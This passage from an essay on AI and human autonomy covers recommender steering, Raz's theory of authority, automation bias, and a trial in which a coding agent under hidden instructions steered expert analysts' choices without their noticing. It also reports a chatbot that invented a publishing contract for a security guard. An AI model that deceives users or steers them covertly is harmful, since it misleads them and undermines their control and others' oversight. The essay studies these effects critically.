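| 2 (601 people), no contact with the system first | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| 2, after contact with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| 3 (303 people), hypothetical everyday choices | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Across the first two studies, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). In one version, participants first talked with a chatbot that asked about things like their last expensive purchase and then said it knew what they would do, but this made no detectable difference. No system made any real prediction, so the label "AI" was enough to produce the effect.

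Naito and Shirado report that the shift reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. The range is wide because a lost dollar is a quarter of the $4 available when Box B is full, but all of the money when it is empty. The figures also include people who would have left the dollar behind anyway, because the comparison is with a group in which everybody takes both boxes.

Why would anyone leave it? One explanation is that people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If they take only Box B, they reason, the AI probably saw that coming, and the box is probably full. Some philosophers consider this rational. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right with probability $a$. Reasoning this way, she expects $3a$ dollars from Box B alone and $4 - 3a$ from both boxes, so leaving the dollar makes sense only if

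$$3a > 4 - 3a, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

In the second study, participants who had heard about the AI put its accuracy at about 62% on average. That is above chance but below two-thirds, so the average participant's belief wasn't strong enough to justify leaving the dollar, even by this reasoning. Those who took one box gave much the same estimates as those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they follow what they expect themselves to do. Some may simply have felt that an AI would predict it if they took both boxes.

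In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last, twice the 15.3% in the second study's comparison groups. Across both halves, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people who keep finding Box B empty learn to take the other box as well. Even so, someone who saw only the accuracy figures could conclude that the AI was getting better.

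The AI in the game influenced participants without steering them, since it favoured neither choice and they knew about the prediction. One of the third study's hypothetical choices is closer to steering. An employer uses AI to predict whether applicants will go to interviews elsewhere, and makes offers only to those it expects not to go. The employer has already decided, so an applicant gains nothing by turning down another company's interview, but the employer gains if applicants do. The effect isn't unique to AI, however. Across the third study's scenarios, predictions by human experts led to the same kind of choice in 36.6% of cases, compared with 26.7% for AI.

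### Feeling free

One explanation for why people may not feel steered is what several writers call the autonomy paradox. *When AI shapes our choices without us noticing*, a researcher's post about a paper on the subject, explains that personalised services make people feel freer than ever by constantly offering choices that suit them, but the same personalisation guides what they choose. The gap between felt and actual control grows, and people continue to take responsibility for decisions that a designer has partly made for them. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) uses the same phrase to introduce research by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro on citizens who use AI to make sense of politics.

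The argument is plausible, but the post says that it did not come from any single experiment or dataset. *The Transparency Paradox* provides a small piece of evidence from an experiment in which 557 business students made organisational decisions with AI recommendations. Students who received little explanation had less to weigh, yet they rated their autonomy slightly higher on average (3.84) than those who received detailed reasons (3.73). The difference is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it was reversed among students who were more open to new experiences.

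A better study would run a flip test and ask the same participants how free they felt. If the paradox is real, personalisation should make people feel freer and also make them easier to sway. It would be wrong if the people who felt freer were harder to sway.

### The illusion of opting

The case for sharing relied on the saver choosing her own aims. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) questions whether people who use AI to make big decisions still choose their own aims.

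Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she recognizes that a decision is life-changing and hard to reverse, and knows what she is giving up. She converts when she is pushed into a new outlook in a way that overrides her agency, and she drifts when she ends up somewhere through a series of small steps without ever noticing a decision. The terms describe how a person enters a new life, not whether it turns out well, so someone can drift into a happy marriage. The illusion of opting arises when AI makes conversion or drift look like opting. The person picks from several options, but a system has already determined which futures look realistic, and she never gets to question that.

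Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised his poems, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where in his town to meet an agent. Neither the agent nor the contract existed. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

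The guard's story involves plain fabrication, which is wrong on any theory. Ji's other example is more typical. A student picks computer science because AI makes it look valuable, just as AI is reducing the number of entry-level coding jobs. But in that case the technology changed the job market, and it isn't clear that any system steered the student. The idea fits better if the saver, at thirty-five, asks an assistant what she should want from her forties. The assistant produces a complete plan in which she stops work at sixty, and five years later she gives that plan to the pension software as her own aim. Each decision follows sensibly from the one before, but she never asks whether she wants to stop work.

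People drifted long before AI, under the influence of parents and schools. Ji accepts that aspirations always have outside influences but sees a danger in AI's speed, because a system can turn a vague inclination into a finished plan before the person has tried it out. Ji wants AI systems to make clear what prediction can't settle about a person's life, fit their guidance to people's circumstances, and help people return to paths that earlier advice closed off. The last two matter most for people who would struggle to recover from a mistake and have few others to ask. No one has yet measured how often the illusion occurs, and doing so would be hard because opting and drifting can leave identical records.

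### Steering that nobody intended

A system can steer people without anyone intending to manipulate them. Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that this is a problem for standard accounts of manipulation, which presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude that many cases of algorithmic curation lack. Klenk's solution is to look at what a system is for. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and it selects videos for that purpose whether or not they give anyone a reason to watch.

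Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman described the mechanism in 2018, in an analysis that AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises. They treat the software as an agent whose reward depends on what the user does. A typical recommender system selects the item with the highest expected click-through rate:

$$\text{item shown} = \arg\max_{i} \; P(\text{click} \mid \text{user}, i)$$

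The formula has no term for whether the click is good for the user, so it scores any method of getting the click only by how well it works. Burr and colleagues distinguish several ways such an agent can get its reward. It can trade by offering something the user wants, nudge by putting one item where she will see it first, coerce by making her sit through an advert to continue, or deceive by promising something that isn't there.

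Suppose a pension app can show a saver one of two articles. Four in a hundred people like her click on "How fees add up", and seven in a hundred click on "Is your pension safe?", so the app shows her the second. It makes her anxious, which nobody at the company intended and perhaps nobody knows. Anxious people check their pensions more often, and the extra clicks lead the app to favour alarming articles even more. Burr and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop and warn that it can steer people away from what benefits them, in the worst cases into compulsive use.

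Optimising a measured target doesn't always do harm. If savers clicked most on the articles that helped them most, the same formula would serve them well. The harm depends on how much the target differs from what people would want on reflection, and on how much the system can influence them.

### Shops, teachers and newspapers

One objection to the steering view is that everyone influences everyone. Supermarkets put sweets by the till, teachers pass on their enthusiasms, and newspapers decide what counts as news. If these influences are compatible with autonomy, the objection goes, software's influence should be too. Klenk agrees in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* that not all influence is wrong. People who hold the steering view usually answer that software differs in its scale, personalisation and concealment.

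Yeung points out that a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of people at once. That scale makes it more important to get the influence right, but it doesn't make any one person's choice less her own, and a national newspaper also reaches millions. The more worrying effect of scale is that errors stop cancelling out. If ten thousand financial advisers each have a favourite kind of fund, their clients end up spread across the market, but a single model that advises all of those clients and favours one kind of fund moves them all the same way.

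Personalisation is harder to assess, because good teachers personalise too. A teacher who sets a problem about league tables for a pupil who is bored by fractions but likes football has personalised the lesson for the pupil's benefit. Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025), in *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, argue similarly that recommender systems can strengthen people's self-control by filtering information, or can act as a kind of remote control. Personalisation therefore supports the steering view only if the system adjusts to something other than the person's own aims. Even then, the argument needs evidence that a tailored message influences people more than a general one, and Yeung calls hypernudges "extremely powerful" without measuring their effect.

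Some critics would object even to personalisation that works perfectly. Cass Sunstein, who helped make nudging famous, has proposed AI "Choice Engines" that correct for a person's biases and leave every option available. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* warns that such a system would be right so often that overriding it "starts to feel like pride". The worry about competence is real, because people who never overrule a system get no practice at judging when they should. But someone who wants help keeping to a savings plan might reasonably accept losing that practice.

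The strongest reply is that the influence is concealed, and people can't weigh an influence they can't find. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions changed what they posted, and critics complained that it hadn't told the users. But shops also hide some of their influence, and Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation may be a matter of degree, with targeted advertising worse than ordinary advertising because its adjustments are subtler. This reply therefore concedes part of the objection, because it treats putting sweets by the till as a minor case of manipulation.

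Personalisation also makes concealment more effective. Every reader of a newspaper gets the same front page, so a rival editor or an annoyed subscriber can point out what it left out. But only the saver sees her list of ten funds. Her brother could open the same app and find ten others, and neither would know the lists differed unless they compared phones.

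## The case that relying on AI can be autonomous

The saver and her brother may see different lists of funds, but on the third view that need not trouble her. Outside influence, on this view, does not in itself threaten autonomy, and letting a better judge decide a question can be a way of governing one's own life.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, accept that a recommender system may lead people to do things they would never have thought of. They argue that this alone doesn't make anyone less autonomous, because people's surroundings always affect their choices. If every outside influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. They worry instead about systems that override a person's needs to serve someone else's interests, especially through manipulation.

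They also reject the idea that autonomous people work everything out alone. Nobody has the time or skill to check everything, though people who promote conspiracy theories often urge others to do their own research. Someone who responds well to reasons will therefore often defer to experts, and a recommender that screens out unreliable sources could support her autonomy.

### Raz's service conception

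The best-known account of when people should defer comes from the philosophy of law. Robert Paul Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, and Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets this claim against Joseph Raz's answer to it. The problem, according to Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, is what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people who follow it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

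- Normal justification: a person acts more in line with the reasons she already has if she follows the authority than if she doesn't.
- Independence: on this matter, it is better for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself.
- Dependence: the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

When these conditions hold, the directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons. This can make her right more often, though it may sound like giving up her judgement. Suppose a driver picks the faster of two roads 70% of the time and a navigation app picks it 90% of the time. If she always follows the app, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she takes the road she would have taken anyway and is right 70% of the time. To benefit from the app, she has to follow it at least sometimes when she disagrees.

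Raz thought that a person who defers in this way is still in charge. He compared following an authority to taking advice or using "technical devices", and said that "one's ultimate self-reliance is preserved" because she uses her own judgement to recognise whom or what to follow. He was writing mainly about governments, which, unlike apps, claim a right to obedience, but his conditions can also be used to test whether relying on a machine serves the user.

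### A navigation app and a medical adviser

Suppose the driver has to reach the airport by six. The app has data about a traffic jam that she can't see, so she will probably do better by following it. She cares about catching her flight, not choosing the roads, so the independence condition holds too. That condition might fail on a free Sunday in a city she has just moved to, when she has a reason to find her own way even if she gets lost.

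The app meets the dependence condition if it picks roads by how quickly they get the driver to her destination, but not if it picks them because a restaurant chain pays to have drivers sent past its restaurants. An app that sends some drivers a slower way to keep a village street quiet is harder to classify. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that an authority may pursue some interests that its subjects don't directly share, as long as it acts mainly on reasons that apply to them.

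Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. Suppose a system estimates that a patient's risk of a stroke in the next ten years is 12% and that a pill would cut it to 8%. If its estimates are better than his doctor's, he should probably believe them. But whether he should take the pill also depends on how much he minds the dizziness it causes, and the system has no information about that unless he supplies it. A system built only to prevent strokes will recommend the pill based on only some of his reasons. So he can defer to the system about the risk and still decide about the pill himself.

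Buijsman and colleagues give NarxCare as a real example of missing reasons. It predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted, using the patient's whole history of medication purchases. That history can include painkillers for a pet, but the system doesn't account for why someone bought them. A doctor who knows the painkillers were for a sick dog has good reason to overrule the system. However, doctors who prescribe more than it advises can get a reputation as overprescribers and may lose their licences. Raz's defence of deference doesn't cover a doctor who complies out of fear, because she isn't using her own judgement to recognise a better judge.

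*Against Deference to Authority* objects that Raz asks for too much deference even by his own standard. It argues that people would do better with a habit of obeying automatically, which they can break when they have reason to. A driver with this habit would follow her navigation app without thinking until it sent her towards a flooded road. This seems right, but the habit works only if she can see that the road is flooded.

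### Tests of ownership

Raz judges an authority by how well it helps a person follow the reasons she already has. Philosophers interested in authenticity ask whether those reasons, and the desires behind them, are really her own.

Harry Frankfurt's answer distinguishes first-order from second-order desires, a distinction that *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) applies to social media feeds. A first-order desire is wanting something, such as a cigarette, and a second-order desire is wanting, or not wanting, to have that desire. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes is acting on a desire he doesn't endorse, and to that extent his will isn't his own. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

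John Christman argues that endorsing a desire in the present isn't enough to make it autonomous. His historical test is whether the person would accept how the desire was formed if she knew about it and considered it with nothing distorting her thinking.

Suppose a man who grew up on guitar bands joins a streaming service. It plays him a techno track, and when he lets it run, it plays him more. Two years later he listens to little else. He passes the endorsement test if he is glad to have found this music, but fails it if he plays techno only because it starts automatically and wishes he still had the patience for whole albums.

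The historical test requires that he be told how he got the taste. If the service just noticed which tracks he finished, he probably won't mind. But suppose it pushed techno late at night, when he was too tired to skip, because those labels charged it less. He might still love the music but resent how he came to love it, in which case he passes the endorsement test and fails Christman's. The opposite can happen with a fondness for his father's country songs, if he has no objection to how he acquired it but finds it embarrassing and wishes he would grow out of it.

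The historical test is hard to apply because people acquire good tastes for silly reasons. A man who took up jazz to impress a girl may later find his motive silly and still enjoy the music. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that theories based on a desire's history struggle to draw a non-arbitrary line between histories that defeat autonomy and ordinary influences.

There is some evidence on how far people endorse their use of social media. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although the researchers offered no incentive, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Many participants evidently wanted to want their phones less. Keeping the limits could also be a sign of autonomy, but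 Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* warns that addicts have moments of resolve too, and that the test is whether a person's considered view governs what she does over time. The twelve-week results suggest that a considered view can govern behavior if people have the right tool.

Brown thinks that recommenders often fail the endorsement test because they learn mainly from behaviour. Someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it or been distracted, and a system that records only the time can't distinguish these cases. But Brown also thinks a feed can help people discover what they want. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a feed. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees a lot of conservative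 religious content, decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and pulls away from her family, although the system showed her that content only because of where she lives.

### Self-control and remote control

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Daniel Dennett (2019) treats autonomy as self-control and distinguishes control from causation. His account doesn't require finding out which desires are truly a person's own. Rain causes a driver to slow down, but it doesn't control her, because it has no target speed and doesn't fall harder if she ignores it. Someone steering her car by radio would control her. A recommender that tries a different item each time a user ignores one is more like the person steering by radio than like the rain.

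Dennett agrees with Sam Harris's remark that "A puppet is free as long as he loves his strings", but adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from anyone who wants to pull them. He thinks people need to keep their thinking private to do this. Recommender systems make that harder because they work by predicting what a person will do next.

Catena and colleagues draw on Dennett for their contrast between recommenders that strengthen self-control and those that act as remote control. Remote control "clamps" a person's degrees of freedom, the independent ways she can vary what she does. A robot arm that can bend at the elbow and turn at the wrist has two degrees of freedom, and locking the wrist leaves it with one.

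Having fewer choices to make can give a person more control over the result. A saver can't compare three hundred funds on fees, risk and holdings all at once. If she tells an app to hide every fund that charges more than 0.3% a year, she has set the limit on fees herself. She can remove it whenever she likes, and meanwhile she can think about risk. If the app's provider instead hides every fund that pays it no commission, her list may be just as short, but the provider has set the limit and she may not know it exists.

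*Autonomy Freedom and Control*, an online essay that draws on Dennett, adds that control depends on understanding as well as on the available actions. The company behind a recommender may have a detailed model of how the saver responds to its lists, while she has almost no idea how her choices affect them. She could then have plenty of options but little control over what appears on her screen.

### What decision support does to competence and authenticity

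Buijsman and colleagues examine how decision support affects both parts of autonomy, during use and over the longer term.

During use, the main threat to competence is that AI systems rarely show when they are failing. Radiologists can see when a patient has breathed during an MRI scan, so they know the image will be poor. But an AI system's output usually looks the same whether it is right or wrong. People therefore can't tell when to stop following it and think for themselves, and so can't reliably tell whether their decisions are advancing their own values. This is a serious problem for the habit of following the system until something looks wrong.

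Over time, people may also lose skills. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had mostly worked with support systems did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Students who reviewed each other's work gave better feedback with AI prompts, but it got worse when the prompts stopped. That study was too short to show that anyone had lost a skill, but it suggests that the students had come to depend on the prompts without learning much from them.

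Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes practice central to autonomy. It says technology can augment people's abilities, configure their choices, simulate their judgement or replace it. Recommenders mostly configure choices and simulate judgement. Language models can augment a researcher's work by drafting summaries, but they also simulate judgement when they supply opinions and arguments. The person still chooses, but from ready-made answers, and she gets less practice at forming her own.

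The essay presents replacement as the most troubling of the four, though its autopilot example is fairly reassuring. Pilots still know how to fly, and people still set the rules for such systems and review the difficult cases. People have less autonomy at the moment of action but regain it in design and oversight. However, it is the engineers and supervisors who regain it, which doesn't help a saver who sets no rules.

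Authenticity can suffer even if a person's values stay the same. Buijsman and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is committed to fairness and uses software to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the software is biased, she acts against her own values without knowing it.

Her values could also change. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making more errors than others after the researchers removed it. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that repeated use could change values in the same way. The experiment gives this limited support, because it covered one unaided task on medical images and a mistaken habit of classification isn't a value. But they make a good case that such a change would be worse than a loss of skill. Removing the system may be enough to restore a skill, whereas a person whose values have changed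 may see nothing to repair. They say she must at least be able to become aware of the change, or she can't judge whether it fits who she is.

### When the system produces the endorsement

The endorsement test works less well for this kind of change. Suppose the streaming service sends the techno listener a yearly summary that calls him an "underground explorer", and he comes to like being one. If asked whether he endorses his taste, he will say yes, but the service helped produce that answer. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe how this can happen. Recommenders sort people into categories, repeated recommendations make those categories more important to them, and someone may come to identify as a fan of a genre that once mattered little to him.

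In his early work, Dworkin answered this kind of case by requiring that a person's endorsement be independent, meaning that it must not result from things like manipulation or hypnosis. Christman similarly requires that nothing distort the person's thinking. A critic can still raise Klenk and Hancock's point that someone else may have shaped the standards a person judges by, but that is as true of parents and friends as of a streaming service.

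It seems more useful to ask whether the listener could still change his mind. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe theories of autonomy, including Christman's, that require critical thinking as well as endorsement. The listener could spend a month with a friend's record collection and see whether he misses techno. If he could drop the taste after a fair trial of something else, it matters less where it came from. He may also have been wrong to see himself as a guitar-band man. People often misjudge their own preferences, and Bonicalzi and colleagues allow that a recommender's description of someone may sometimes be more accurate than his own.

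This reply works well for music, which is easy to sample. It works less well for a saver whose assistant persuaded her to want an early retirement, because she can't try retirement and then get back the years she spent saving for it.

### Advisers that people cannot check

Raz's argument also requires that people be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that an authority meets his conditions. Placani doubts that they can. A user may be unable to compare the value of a better result with the value of deciding for herself, and it may be unclear what the better result would be. Both problems arise when a saver chooses among sound funds.

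Kirby argues that Raz never settled whether an authority can be legitimate only if people believe it is. If their belief is required, following the authority expresses their own judgement, but if it isn't, an authority can be legitimate over people who have no idea that it serves them. An AI system could likewise serve a saver well without her reliance on it being autonomous. Her reliance is autonomous only if it rests on good grounds for thinking that the system is the better judge.

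How hard it is to get such grounds varies enormously. Suppose an adviser's answers beat a person's own by an average of $d$, and the difference varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $n$ independent comparisons, the average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The advantage is twice that error, a common threshold for taking it seriously, when

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

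Say two colleagues drive home to the same street, one with a navigation app and one without. If the app saves 4 minutes on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 8 minutes, they need 16 trips to be fairly sure that it helps. If an AI adviser's funds beat a saver's own picks by 1 percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, she needs 100 years to be equally sure.

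One reply is that people can't check their doctors either. They rely on licences, second opinions and other patients' experience, and Raz would hardly say that this costs them their self-reliance. The saver could look for similar evidence about an AI adviser, and she can compare fees in an afternoon. This is a good answer to doubts about the adviser's competence, but a weaker one to doubts about whose ends it serves. A good record doesn't show whether the adviser, when two funds are equally good, picks the one that pays its owner. A second opinion helps only if the second adviser has no stake in the same fund.

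The case for calling reliance on AI autonomous is therefore strongest when mistakes show up quickly and the person's aims are easy to state, as on the drive to the airport. It is weaker for the saver, whose mistakes take longer to show up and whose aims are harder to state.

### Where the three views part

People who hold the three views could agree about most of these cases in principle and still disagree about real AI systems, because they expect different things to be true of those systems.

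The views differ on how much a person's own input changes the outcome. If savers with very different aims end up in the same fund because the system listed it first, it is hard to say that they shared the decision. The same finding would count less against the third view, that relying on AI can be autonomous, since a driver who always takes the app's route may have good reasons for letting it choose. But that view requires people to follow an adviser less when it is less reliable or when its owner has a stake in the answer.

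The steering view depends on people missing much of the system's influence, or at least not weighing it. Christman's test and Raz's condition on what people can find out don't require anyone to notice the influence at the time. They depend more on whether people could discover it later, and whether they would still accept the choice once they knew. A study that only asks participants whether they noticed the influence doesn't test either of these.

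Evidence that systems change what people want would damage the third view most. Raz judges an adviser by the reasons a person already has, and the case for sharing also depends on aims she brings to the decision. If a streaming service can get its listeners to like whatever costs it least to license, it will appear to serve their tastes very well, even though it shaped those tastes. To test for this, researchers would have to vary recommendations at random and measure people's tastes outside the service before and after.

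## How far people follow AI advice

Psychologists began measuring how far people follow machines well before machines could argue for their advice. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. An automated system warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed the engine working normally. All the pilots who got the warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

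In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the system's recommendation despite better evidence. Students who monitored gauges with a very reliable aid made both kinds. When the aid missed something, they did worse than students who had no aid. In medicine, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation Bias* (2012), found that wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect decision 26% more likely.

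Other researchers found that people give up on algorithms too easily. For *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. People who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A little control may therefore make people more willing to accept the rest of what a machine proposes, which is a concern where leaving the final decision to a person is meant to be a safeguard.

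The two sets of findings are compatible if people start out trusting a machine and then react strongly to the mistakes they see. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) supports the first part. In most of its experiments, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But nearly all of this research used questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't show what people do when an AI system recommends one of two sound options.

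### Fifty analysts and a coin

Herdagdelen and colleagues designed their trial for that case. Each of the 50 analysts played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of members had signed up. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity.

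新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that 65% of the analysts had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. All of them had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what caused what. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make five decisions. Turner lists both options for each decision.

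| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

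A competent analyst could defend either of two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in productivity on farms that joined with the change on farms that didn't over the same period. The alternative compares the two groups' productivity directly and adjusts for other differences between them.

These choices can easily decide the outcome. Suppose the advice helps farms grow 6% more per hectare, but they spend 5% more on seed and fertiliser. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a 6% gain, well above the board's threshold, while one who measures yield per dollar spent finds a gain of only about 1% (1.06/1.05 ≈ 1.01). Both used the same data correctly, but they would give the board opposite advice.

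The researchers told the agent in hidden instructions which side the coin had picked for each of the five decisions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other one.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time, which gives the 72-point gap on the flip test. If each analyst had an independent 86% chance of following the agent on each decision, about 55% of them would follow it on all four. If they ignored the agent, about 6% would match it on all four by chance.

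Analysts were more likely to follow the agent because it usually stated its position before they had taken one. KIberblick reports that this happened in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a group discussion to stay close to the first number anyone mentions, but adds that many analysts probably had no opinion yet for the agent to change.

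Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when it agreed (inferred from the reported difference of 53 percentage points). The difference is highly significant, but the 60% may come from few cases. If analysts took a side first in at most 23% of about 200 decisions, and the coin set the agent against them in half of those, it disagreed with them in at most about two dozen decisions.

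### What happened to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a much smaller direct effect on the fifth decision, whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the result does not show that the lean had no effect.

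Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's lean could get analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate, such as ending the service after finding that it raised productivity by 6%. The difference was 23 points, which again wasn't significant (p = 0.110), so there is no firm evidence that the lean had this effect.

The AI may not have needed to steer the final recommendation directly. In an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four earlier decisions, each set by a coin flip, correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could weigh the final recommendation carefully and still reach the one the leans favored, because those leans had largely determined the estimate.

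This result is less certain than the 72-point gap. The researchers hadn't committed to the analysis in advance. Four coin flips also have 16 possible outcomes, and a rule based on them could seem to predict 50 or fewer recommendations well partly by luck. But the mechanism is easy to understand, since each choice could move the estimate by several points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%.

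A reviewer would struggle to spot an AI agent's influence in a finished report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data in politics, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. Yet 86% of their reports passed an independent methodological review by AI, and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. When a report contains no error, a reviewer needs to know what results other choices would have produced, and few reports include this information.

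### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when the researchers asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that no analyst suspected the agent had been given a side to argue, and that those who had followed the agent every time it leaned toward an option were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

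The agent argued its case openly, and the analysts could have argued back. Nearly half of them also did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Many headline writers therefore went too far when they took the result to mean that the analysts had no idea they were being influenced. So did the economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind, whom 新智元 quotes describing the result as classic subconscious manipulation.

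The 15% figure is also hard to interpret. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will probably say that the farms are short of land, and won't usually add that a colleague or a textbook gave her the idea. Someone convinced by a good argument will repeat it, but so will someone who accepted the choice without thinking and needs a reason later. Herdagdelen and colleagues accept that they can't tell which analysts the agent persuaded and which just went along with it.

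The answers do show that an analyst's explanation is poor evidence of how she reached her decision. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A manager who read these explanations would find sensible reasons presented as the analyst's own, and could not tell that she would have given equally sensible reasons for the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way.

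### An ordinary agent has leans too

The trial's agents had hidden instructions to favour one side, so its results may not apply to the agents most people use. Without such instructions, an agent might lay out both options or wait for a question. KIberblick quotes the researchers' view that the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

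The researchers partly answered this objection by running the agent with no assigned lean. It picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Five decisions with two options each have 32 possible outcomes, so an agent with no preferences would pick any particular set about 3% of the time. An ordinary agent therefore has leans of its own, which barely vary from run to run. The check doesn't show how strongly it would argue for them. Without instructions to make a case, it might influence people less than the agents in the trial did.

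If it influenced them as much, the results could be misleading in a way that no single analysis would reveal. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly between the two measures of productivity, and that each of ten teams uses an agent that favours yield per hectare. Each team would then have an 86% chance of choosing that measure, and all ten would choose it about 22% of the time. Without the agent, all ten would choose the same measure only 0.2% of the time. Someone reading the ten reports might take the agreement as confirmation. A second Chinese account, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), mentions the researchers' warning about false consensus, which they extend to research on whether AI systems are safe.

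The trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and experts in crop yields might have had firmer views about how to measure them. Just under a third of the analysts had no more than two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This makes little difference to the 72-point gap, which no reasonable change to the analysis would remove, but it is a reason for caution about the borderline results. Anthropic was also testing its own agent, although a company would have little reason to invent the main finding.

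### The analysts who worked without AI

Eleven other analysts did the same task without an agent and appeared to do much worse. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or coding, compared with 6% of those done with AI. Their median time was also longer, at 90 minutes instead of 65.

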